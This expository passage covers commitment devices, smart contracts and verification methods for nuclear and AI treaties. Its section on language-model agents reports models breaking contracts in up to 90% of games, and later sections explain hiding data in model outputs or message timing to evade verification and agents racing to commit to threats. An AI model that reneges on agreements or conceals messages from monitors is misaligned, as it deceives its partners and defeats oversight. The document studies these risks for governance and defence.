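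Lawyers can be another. Two people in a divorce face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else. Each person can also appear without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect, and no lawyer can tell in advance which it will be. With the payoffs from Rule 2, A gets:

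| A's choice | B hires flexible | B hires tough | B cooperates alone | B defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate alone** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect alone** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A does at least as well by hiring the flexible lawyer as by making any other choice. The same is true for B, so both hire flexible lawyers and each get 3.

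The general theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many moves. A single set of voluntary devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its guaranteed minimum. This goes further than Tennenholtz's result because the two sides can also coordinate their random choices. For example, suppose only one of two coalitions, A and B, can use the channel at a time. Whichever uses it gets 10 and the other gets 0, but if both insist, each gets 2. A coin toss would be fair, but neither trusts the other's coin. So each builds a secret random choice of heads or tails into its device. A gets the channel if the choices match, and B gets it if they differ. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot shift the odds, and each gets 5 on average.

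### Revealing a secret only to a side that has bound itself

All this assumes that A and B know each other's payoffs. In Fearon's account of war, the two sides often don't, and they are afraid to reveal their secrets. Forges added private information to the theory in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), but the players in that model cannot prove what they know. They can therefore reach only agreements under which nobody would gain by lying, which excludes some of the best deals.

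*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removed the restriction by letting a device control what a player reveals as well as what it does. The paper illustrates the need for this with a model of war that fits the strait well. B proposes a division of the channel without knowing whether A's fleet is weak or strong. A's harbour defences have a gap at one of two sites, and inspectors who measured the fleet would also learn which site it is. Suppose B would gain 10 by raiding the right site and lose 15 by raiding the wrong one. At even odds, a raid brings 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 on average, so B leaves the harbour alone. After an inspection, B would know which site to raid and be certain to gain 10. A therefore refuses inspectors even if its fleet is strong. If B thinks A is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong A fights.

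A conditional device solves this problem for both sides. A's device reveals A's information only if B has submitted the agreed device, which rules out a raid and fixes a division based on what the inspectors find. Otherwise, A's device reveals nothing and punishes B. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as it would be if the other players punished it while keeping their information private. If B switches to another device, it learns nothing and is punished, which by assumption leaves it no better off than the agreement would have. The agreement no longer has to make lying unprofitable, because the other side's actions depend on verified facts.

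Program equilibrium with full information cannot solve this problem because it assumes that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to write programs that solve it, by extending Oesterheld's simulation method. They present their result as an upper limit on cooperation that current systems cannot reach. A player in their model can withhold information but cannot fake it, so in practice somebody has to make inspection reliable. Because B cannot unlearn where the gap is, its promise not to raid has to last until A has closed the gap.

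### Deposits that pay out by themselves

Of the tools already in wide use, smart contracts come closest to a commitment device. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

1. The parties agree on the code and publish it on the ledger. After that, neither can change it.
2. Each party transfers a deposit to the contract and can no longer withdraw it at will.
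3. The contract receives data that show whether the agreed condition holds.
4. The code returns the deposit or pays it to someone else, without asking either party.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one AI agent hiring another to run a computation. The first agent deposits the fee in a contract, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the fee. The agents could not sue each other, but this arrangement means they don't have to trust each other.

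Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, work out what rational players would do with such contracts. Each contract responds to the other player's action, so the Prisoner's Dilemma allows only four: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. If both sides commit to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments, and the theory assumes that they get the better one. If A matches and B commits to defect, only mutual defection is consistent and B gets 1. Matching also protects A, since A never cooperates alone. But with contracts this simple, the shops' problem returns. If one side matches and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments, and the model simply ranks that case below all others.

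A contract can control only what its ledger records, so it can hold money but cannot stop a ship. For Rule 1, a deposit of 3 from each side would be enough to deter a breach. Someone would still have to enter the radar reports, and whoever controls those reports could control whether a deposit is forfeited. If A's forfeited deposit went to B, B would also have a reason to provoke a breach. For Rule 2, the deposit would have to exceed 40, and the contract would seldom receive the evidence it needs to act.

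People can also change the ledger itself. In 2016 an attacker used a bug to drain about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the network then switched to a version of the ledger that returned the investors' money, which showed that enough people acting together can undo what a contract has done. A rival with a state's resources might organise such a switch, or take over enough of the network's computers.

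*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) collects further lessons from attacks on working contracts. The operator of the computer that orders incoming transactions sees them before they take effect. The operator can insert a transaction just before or after someone else's and profit at that person's expense. In an auction, it can wait for the bids and then add a fake one to raise the price the winner pays.

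Bribery is another danger. Sun and colleagues give the example of a traffic signal that tells two drivers at random who goes first. Each gets about 4.3 on average if both obey, but a driver who bribes the operator to always show them "go" gets 7. Because the signal is supposed to be random, no single result proves that anything was wrong. A driver can also tamper with a car so that it misreads the signal, and the commitment is then carried out correctly on false input. If A and B let a neutral computer decide whose ships pass first, they would have to guard against both bribery and tampering.

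### How language-model agents handle contracts

Current AI models readily break promises when nothing enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts over eleven simulated weeks, with instructions to maximise their own payoff. Against a partner that kept the contract as long as they did, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Easier contracts did not make the models more reliable. Forbidding them to break the contract, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but usually reduced profit. A coalition could give its agents such an instruction, but its rival would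 have to trust that it had done so.

Automatic enforcement helps agents cooperate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a board game in which two copies of a model must each cross coloured squares and pay with chips, some of which only the other has. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Averaged over six models, most of them from 2025, players failed to keep 32% of these promises. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code that transferred the chips automatically, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that a judge model interpreted at every turn. With the ordinary-language contracts, the agents seem to have relied too heavily on the wording and neglected the extra trades they still needed.

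*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods across four dilemmas. All six models defected when they met once and nothing bound them. Two methods restored cooperation best: contracts that made payments depend on each player's action, and a mediator to which players could hand their decision. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. These results are encouraging for contracts, but in all of these games the software observes every move and controls every payoff, whereas in the strait it would control only the deposits.

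### Extortion, races and misfires

A contract that secures a promise can also secure a threat. Suppose A demands a toll of 10 from B and threatens to close the channel, which would cost each side 20. B can safely refuse, because A would lose 20 by closing the channel and gain nothing. Now suppose A deposits 25 in a contract that destroys the money if B has not paid and the channel is still open. If B refuses, closing the channel costs A 20 and leaving it open costs 25, so A will close it. B therefore does better to pay 10 than to lose 20, and A collects the toll and recovers its deposit. Gudmundsson and Hougaard note research on this use of smart contracts, in which a player profits by committing to a response that would otherwise be irrational.

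B's best defence is to commit first. If B has already deposited 15 that it forfeits by paying any toll, it loses 25 by paying and at most 20 by refusing. A can see that its threat would fail, so it has no reason to make it. But A can anticipate this defence, so both sides want to commit first, before they have thought it through or found out what the other has done. If both deploy their contracts in the same minute, B refuses, A closes the channel, and each loses 20. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Software agents can commit within milliseconds, which leaves their principals no time to intervene. Sun and colleagues expect agents to fight for the first move in other ways too, such as flooding the network so that a rival's commitment arrives late.

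Devices can also fire by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A fully automatic device would have no one to make that judgment. If ships in the strait meet 50 times a day and the radar wrongly reports a breach once in 10,000 meetings, a device that acts on every report will punish an innocent side almost twice a year. A and B could add a human who can stop it, but each would wonder whether that person would stop it after a real breach too.

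### Why promises may have the advantage

Leskelä argues that there is some reason for optimism because most ways to prove an intention need the other side's help. B has to study A's agent, pay for a verifier or send inspectors. B will gladly do so if A is offering a deal, but can refuse if A is preparing a threat, which then loses much of its force. For the same reason, a kidnapper cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostage.

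Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, whose workings are obvious without anyone's help and which suit destruction better than trade. This exception matters a great deal for A and B. Anyone can read the toll contract on a public ledger, and it needs only two facts, whether B has paid and whether the channel is open. A promise to keep Rule 2 needs much more. So the argument is strongest for complex agents and weaker where simple devices are available.

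*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2021) develops another approach, which accepts that threats will happen and makes them less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and someone better off. Suppose A and B leave the bargaining over the channel to their agents, which sometimes fail to agree and close it, so that each side loses 20. Beforehand, the principals instruct both agents to close the channel for only an hour if bargaining breaks down, so that each side loses 1, but to bargain exactly as if a full closure were at stake. The agents then reach the same agreements as before, and each side loses 1 instead of 20 in a breakdown. The improvement is "safe" because neither principal has to predict how the bargaining will go.

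The arrangement works only if the agents really treat the cheap closure as an expensive one. If A's agent took the lower cost into account, it might threaten more often, and B could end up worse off. Each side therefore needs proof of the other's instructions to its agent. Leskelä notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves point out that the principals must already be able to commit their agents to the altered goals.

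### Could the United States promise restraint?

Sometimes only one side has to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States seems about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival. A rival might attack first to prevent this. To avoid such a war, the United States would have to convince the rival that it would not use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

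This is Powell's commitment problem with AI in place of a new fleet. In the earlier example, A gains 260 by breaking the agreed split once its fleet arrives. A model in Patell and Guest's appendix implies that A's promise becomes credible if A would lose at least 260 by breaking it. B could then count on its 400 from the split and would have no reason to attack today for 390.

For a promise to bind, the state must suffer the loss only if it breaks the promise. Spending money simply to show goodwill proves nothing here, because an aggressive state would spend it too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding an early attack. Public promises do attach a penalty to a breach, but American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant power could ignore foreign opinion. Patell and Guest see two general difficulties. A penalty that is huge today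 could be trivial for a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The people in power also change, and those who remain may want different things once domination is possible.

Patell and Guest's stronger proposals are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. It could build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Sensors could also automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if they detected an American first strike. This last idea brings back the danger of misfires, since an adversary could gain by faking the signal. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

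They are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, as it would be in practice. Suppose B would lose 30 from a preventive war and 100 from domination by A. B does better to wait if it thinks the chance of domination is below 30%. If B's estimate is 40%, imperfect measures that together lower it to 25% are enough to prevent the war. But to lower B's estimate by promising limits on what American AI systems can or will do, the United States would have to convince B that the systems B knows about really have those limits and that there are no other systems.

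## Inspection that both host and inspector can trust

To check Rule 2, B needs evidence of what A's agents send abroad. Suppose A accepts a sealed recorder on each of its outgoing network lines. Each recorder reports once a day whether any traffic went to the controls of B's power grid. A is the host, the side whose site or system the other side examines, and B is the inspector. A recorder built by B may also copy A's secrets, while one built by A may report "no" whatever happens.

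This double problem first arose in nuclear arms control. According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the host certifies the equipment, checking that it is safe to let in and reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer. The inspector authenticates it, checking that its answers are genuine. The host needs total confidence and the inspector only "appropriate" confidence, but either can veto the equipment. The different standards make sense because a leaked secret can't be taken back, while an inspector that misses one breach may catch the next.

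The two checks also interfere with each other. After A has searched the recorder alone in a laboratory for hidden transmitters, B cannot be sure that A returned it unchanged. After the recorder has been used, A will not let B take it home, because its memory may contain secrets.

A method called cut and choose helps with this. A builds ten identical recorders, and B picks one at random for use and dismantles the other nine. If A has tampered with one recorder, B has a 90% chance of finding it. If A has tampered with several, B is certain to find at least one, provided B's engineers can recognise tampering.

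### Signed data that the host can read

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit underground nuclear tests. Each needed seismic sensors on the other's soil, where the host would control both the site and the link that carried the data back. The host could replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day. Encrypting the data would prevent this, but then the host would not know what the sensor was sending out of its territory.

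Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. His solution lets the host read everything without being able to forge any of it. It uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, and knowing the decryption key does not help anyone find the encryption key.

1. The sensor adds an agreed pattern, such as 16 zeros, to each 48-bit measurement.
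2. It encrypts the result with a secret key that exists only inside the sealed package.
3. The host, which has the decryption key, decrypts the message and checks that it contains only the measurement and the zeros. It then forwards the encrypted version.
4. The inspector decrypts the message with the same key and accepts it if the zeros are there.

A random message from the host has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something ending in 16 zeros. The host can test its attempts with its own key, so a real system needs a much longer pattern. Before such pairs of keys existed, the host received the key only after each message had gone out. It therefore had to trust the inspector until then, as Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*.

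Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security textbook, describes the rest of the design. Engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so that the seismometers would detect any attempt to disturb the package. The package generated its keys only after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a side could have disowned an inconvenient message by claiming that an official had defected with the key.

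Simmons later linked several authentication channels, one from each party. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he concluded that each party then needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire, and an outside arbitrator can also check the data.

This method has gone further in practice than any other way of making an instrument acceptable to both sides. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's FACT Site*, a deployable seismic system supplied data in the late 1980s to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2014) describe stations with signed data and locked vaults fitted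 with a switch that reports any intrusion. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. In April 2026 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, was still training station operators to generate keys.

### A hidden channel in the signature

In 1978 the United States considered a plan to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow a single signed bit, "missile" or "no missile", through an American facility. Moscow could then count the missiles without learning where they were. Ten more bits per message would ruin the plan, because they are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

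Simmons noticed that a sensor could smuggle those bits out in the signature. In his simplest example, the sensor secretly has a second encryption key. Messages made with either key decrypt to the same "missile", so the host finds nothing wrong. The inspector knows both keys and can tell which one the sensor used, so the choice of key conveys one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

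Some ordinary signature schemes have room for far more. In one by Taher Elgamal, the signer needs a fresh random number for each message. A toy version uses the prime 23 and the base 5, which everyone knows. The signer's secret key is 3, and its public key is 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. To sign the message 8 with the random number 9, the sensor does the following:

1. It divides 5⁹ by 23 and keeps the remainder, *x* = 11.
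2. It solves 8 = 3*x* + 9*y*, counting only remainders on division by 22, and gets *y* = 7.
3. It sends 8, 11 and 7.

The host checks that 10¹¹ × 11⁷ and 5⁸ leave the same remainder on division by 23. Both leave 16, so the signature is valid. But 9 might be the number of a silo instead of a random number. An inspector who knows the secret key can solve 8 = 3 × 11 + 7*r* (again with remainders on division by 22) and recover *r* = 9. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the host cannot recover *r* or tell that anything is hidden.

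Anderson's chapter describes another trick for the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later American standard. The signer tries random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature identify the silo, which takes about 1,000 attempts. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that the most popular schemes could by then hide a couple of hundred bits per signature.

The remedy is a signature scheme such as deterministic RSA, where each message has only one possible signature. The host would also have to release messages on a fixed schedule, since a sensor could otherwise send information by reporting slightly early or late.

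The United States never carried out the missile plan. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that Simmons blamed its cost, not the flaw, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) considered the flaw easy to prevent. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the event, and one reader of the blog suspects that he named the wrong missile. However, anyone can check the mathematics behind the hidden channel.

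### Constants that one side supplied

Two sides that share a cryptographic standard have to agree on its constants, and whoever picks them could hide a weakness there. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that are now widely used for digital signatures. The main ones have the equation *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated using remainders after division by a large prime. Nearly every value of *b* seems to be secure, but someone who knew of a rare weak type of curve could have picked *b* to produce one, creating a backdoor, a weakness that only its maker knows how to use.

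NIST derived each *b* from a number called a seed with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work back from a desired *b* to a seed. The only way to cheat was to try a huge number of seeds until one gave a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that it was reasonable to suspect the agency of cheating, because it did put a backdoor in a standard random number generator. Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled making the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he could not remember the exact words, and nobody could reproduce the seeds from it.

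Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from a computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing a separate program that produces the same seeds. For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

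This left the NSA little room to cheat. Valsorda allows for 16 candidate curves per second over two years, or about 63 million seconds, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The attack that critics described in 2017 would have needed about 2⁷⁰ choices. If one curve in 2⁷⁰ were weak, a search through 2³⁰ would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. However, about half the seeds that pass every known test do not appear in the standard, and nobody knows why. The discovery concerns only where the constants came from, so the curves could still have a weakness that nobody planted.

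The NSA seems to have acted in good faith, but it had kept no record that would prove this, and suspicion held back adoption of the curves. A and B could avoid this problem by choosing constants together. Each side picks a random number and publishes its hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. Then both sides reveal their numbers, add them, and keep an agreed number of final digits. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The side that reveals second could refuse to do so if it disliked the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach.

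### Instruments that only answer yes or no

Sometimes the measurement itself is secret. The gamma rays from a nuclear warhead show that it contains plutonium, but they also reveal details of its design. An information barrier is equipment that makes such a measurement and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. It can test for attributes, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, or compare the item with a stored template from a known warhead.

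Human inspectors remember whatever they see, whereas software can be limited to what the job requires, and both sides can read it beforehand. This is one reason Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects similar methods to work for an AI treaty between the United States and China. The two sides also have to fix the question in advance, because an inspector who could keep changing the threshold could use ten yes-or-no answers to narrow the mass of plutonium to about a thousandth of the possible range.

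Britain and Norway began to test the idea in 2007. In an exercise in Norway in 2009, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a weapon, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The teams jointly developed an information barrier with a green and a red light. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on escorting inspectors through a secret site. The project showed that a state with nuclear weapons and one without can develop such equipment together. But the two countries are allies, so the project provides much less evidence about whether the equipment would work if the host were determined to cheat.

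From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency also worked on information barriers for inspecting plutonium from dismantled weapons. None of these barriers entered routine use, and no treaty has yet used one to confirm that a warhead is real. The main difficulty is still the barrier itself. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make inspection systems considerably more complex and therefore hard to certify and authenticate.

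### Chips too old to have been sabotaged

A modern processor has billions of transistors, and either side could suspect that the other had altered some of them. Dismantling a sample of the chips may not reveal the tampering. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the visible layout the same.

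Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed a way around this in 2019, in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. They built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple II home computer. The prototype measures gamma rays and compares them with a template. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped them from photographs. Its makers had no reason to rig it to cheat at a warhead inspection decades later. Because many of these chips are still around, each side can buy its own from collectors.

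The host could still put a modern chip in an old casing, so the two sides would have to open a random sample of chips and examine the detector and the power supply. No treaty has used such a device. It suits only small jobs, because a processor this slow can count gamma rays but could not keep up with the traffic of a data centre.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid collecting the secret at all, so they adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the concept to work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s.

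In an example with marbles, A has two cups and wants to prove to B that they hold the same number without revealing that number, which is 30. A secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. B decides which cup A pours into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. A would have filled the buckets to make the total 100 whatever the number in the cups, so the count doesn't reveal that number.

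Suppose that the second cup contains only 20 marbles. A could prepare one bucket with 70 and another with 80, but B would match them to the right cups only half the time. Otherwise B would count 110 and 90. A's chance of escaping detection through five rounds is 1 in 32. This fits the slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), which give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

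For a warhead, a beam of neutrons replaces the marbles.

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, preferably from a deployed missile, where a state is unlikely to keep a fake. The host presents a second warhead for comparison.
2. The host secretly exposes two arrays of detectors to neutrons, so that each already contains the negative of the reference warhead's image.
3. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which warhead.
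4. The neutron beam adds the positive image. If the warheads match, every detector ends up with the same expected count.

In a simulation in the same slides, that count is 5,000. Suppose 1,200 neutrons should reach a detector behind a dense part of the warhead. The host preloads about 3,800 to bring the total to about 5,000. If a fake lets 1,500 through, the total is about 5,300. Neutron counts scatter by roughly the square root of their average, here about 71, so an excess of 300 is very unlikely to be chance. The scatter does not reveal the secret either, because it depends only on the total, not on how much of it was preloaded. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reports that, in simulations, the method could distinguish well between a genuine item and one with material removed.

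The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment by Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and colleagues that used arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

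A fake with the right shape but made from a different isotope might be harder to catch this way. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a method that checks both geometry and isotopes, and likewise protects the data without electronics or software. No treaty has adopted either method. Both also require the host to be careful, because the detectors record part of the secret image if the host preloads an array wrongly or misaligns a genuine warhead.

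### How many items to inspect

Inspectors can rarely examine everything. Suppose A declares 1,000 items, 20 of them are in breach, and B inspects 50 at random. B misses the breach only if all 20 are among the 950 items that it leaves alone. The probability of that is

950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 931/981 ≈ 0.355,

so B finds at least one with a probability of about 64.5%.

| Items inspected out of 1,000 | Chance of finding a breach if 20 are in breach | If 5 are in breach | If 1 is in breach |
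|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.5% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 64.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| 138 | 95.0% | 52.5% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 98.9% | 67.3% | 20.0% |

When 20 items are in breach, going from 50 inspections to 100 raises the chance of finding at least one by almost 24 percentage points, but going from 100 to 200 adds only 11. The total number of items hardly matters if the share in breach stays the same. If 2% of 100,000 items were in breach, 50 inspections would still find at least one about 64% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single violation, which may be all that a coalition needs to black out its rival.

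These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a breach. If inspectors recognise only half the breaches they encounter, the chance of finding at least one in 50 inspections falls from 64.5% to about 40%. A must also not know in advance which items B will inspect, or it can make those items compliant first.

Sampling is less useful for checking a total. Anderson's chapter describes a later approach to missiles in which the Soviets could name 20 silos and the Americans would uncover them for Soviet satellites. In the plan with 1,000 silos, a random sample of 20 would contain two missiles on average if the United States kept to its 100, and four if it had secretly built 200. If the Soviets raised the alarm at five or more, they would wrongly accuse a compliant United States about 4% of the time and catch the doubled force only about 37% of the time. ScienceBlogs mentions that random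 checks had seemed too inaccurate for that plan.

These calculations cover only what A has declared. If A keeps its 20 forbidden items in a building that is not on the list, B can inspect all 1,000 declared items and find nothing. B therefore also needs a way to look elsewhere, such as satellites or a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. It also helps to give every permitted item a tag that A cannot copy, because a single untagged item found anywhere then proves a breach, and B no longer has to count the rest. Such tags work for physical objects like missiles and AI chips, but A can copy an agent's software to an undeclared server within minutes.

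## Checking which AI systems the other side runs

A can easily copy an agent, but not the chips the agent needs. Only a few factories make the chips for leading AI models, and a data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, as much as a small town. Most proposals for checking AI systems therefore start with the chips. B finds out where A's chips are, and A accounts for the work they do. That work is either training, which creates or changes a model, or inference, which runs a finished one.

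### One check from end to end

Suppose A tells B that a data centre with 10,000 AI chips runs only three agents, which steer ships, buy electricity and guard A's grid, and that nobody trains new models there. B wants to check this without A having to reveal the agents. No complete system for doing this exists yet, but two designs cover most of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) explains how to record a data centre's traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified data center" for examining such records.

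1. A keeps a full record of every job: the program, the model's weights, the inputs and outputs, and any random numbers used. It sends B only a hash of each record, which fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. Every cable into the data centre passes through a gateway that hashes all traffic in both directions. B receives these hashes too.
3. B picks some of the jobs at random.
4. A takes the full records of those jobs to a small data centre that both sides have examined and guard together. Software there confirms that the records match the earlier hashes, runs the jobs again and compares the outputs. It can also apply B's own tests, which A does not get to see in advance.
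5. The facility displays "yes" or "no" and erases the data.

If A has falsified one record in 1,000, B has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record in 3,200 picks. That is good enough to catch a long training run, but sampling would probably miss a probe of B's grid, so for Rule 2 the facility would have to search all outgoing traffic. This takes much less computing than rerunning every job, but A would have to bring all its traffic to the facility.

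The gateway has to satisfy both sides. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, B's processor calculates the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives A a copy of everything B receives, so A can confirm that only hashes leave. Each side relies only on its own processors, much as Simmons recommended for treaty sensors. The gateway sends traffic out on a fixed schedule so that A cannot hide messages in the timing. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

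Stopping A from hiding data in the words its models produce is harder. To rule this out, the second run has to produce exactly the same words as the first. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes the model's next word. If the facility tolerates such differences, it leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues report that exact repetition is already possible on the same hardware with the same settings, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that achieves it for a leading model.

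### Attestation, and whose signature it rests on

A's chips could also report what they are running. Many processors can create a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area that should keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs in it. In attestation, the chip signs a report of which software is in the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

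1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software before running it. It also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory.
3. B sends a fresh random number, so that A cannot replay an old report. The chip signs this number together with the hashes.
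4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, B sends its data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

The report shows that a particular chip is running particular software, but not that the software is harmless. To check that, B has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. The report doesn't cover A's other chips.

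The report depends on a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. As Trask and colleagues explain, the guarantee fails if the manufacturer and the machine's operator work together against the user. A company that rents computers can reasonably assume they won't, but a state may be able to order its manufacturers to do so. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if A were the United States, it could have one of them certify a key that the government holds. B would then receive reports that passed every check but described software that was not running anywhere. The United States would have the same reason to doubt reports signed by a Chinese manufacturer.

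Ordinary customers can't yet use attestation to check the best-known models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google did not offer it through its interface for Gemini models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such service.

### What the pilots tested

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests.

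Each side first supplied mock material so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real model or data. Both sides read and approved the program. The real model and data then went over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test and sent the result only to the researcher. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the model and data and running the test took only 71 seconds of that.

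The demonstration showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out. It did not show that an enclave can protect real secrets, since the material was public and neither side tried to cheat. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, and attestation relied on services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. Harack nevertheless argues that this approach could be applied at scale today for commercial models.

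A test with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's private models, with prompts that Google could not see. AVERI, an American research institute, used unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

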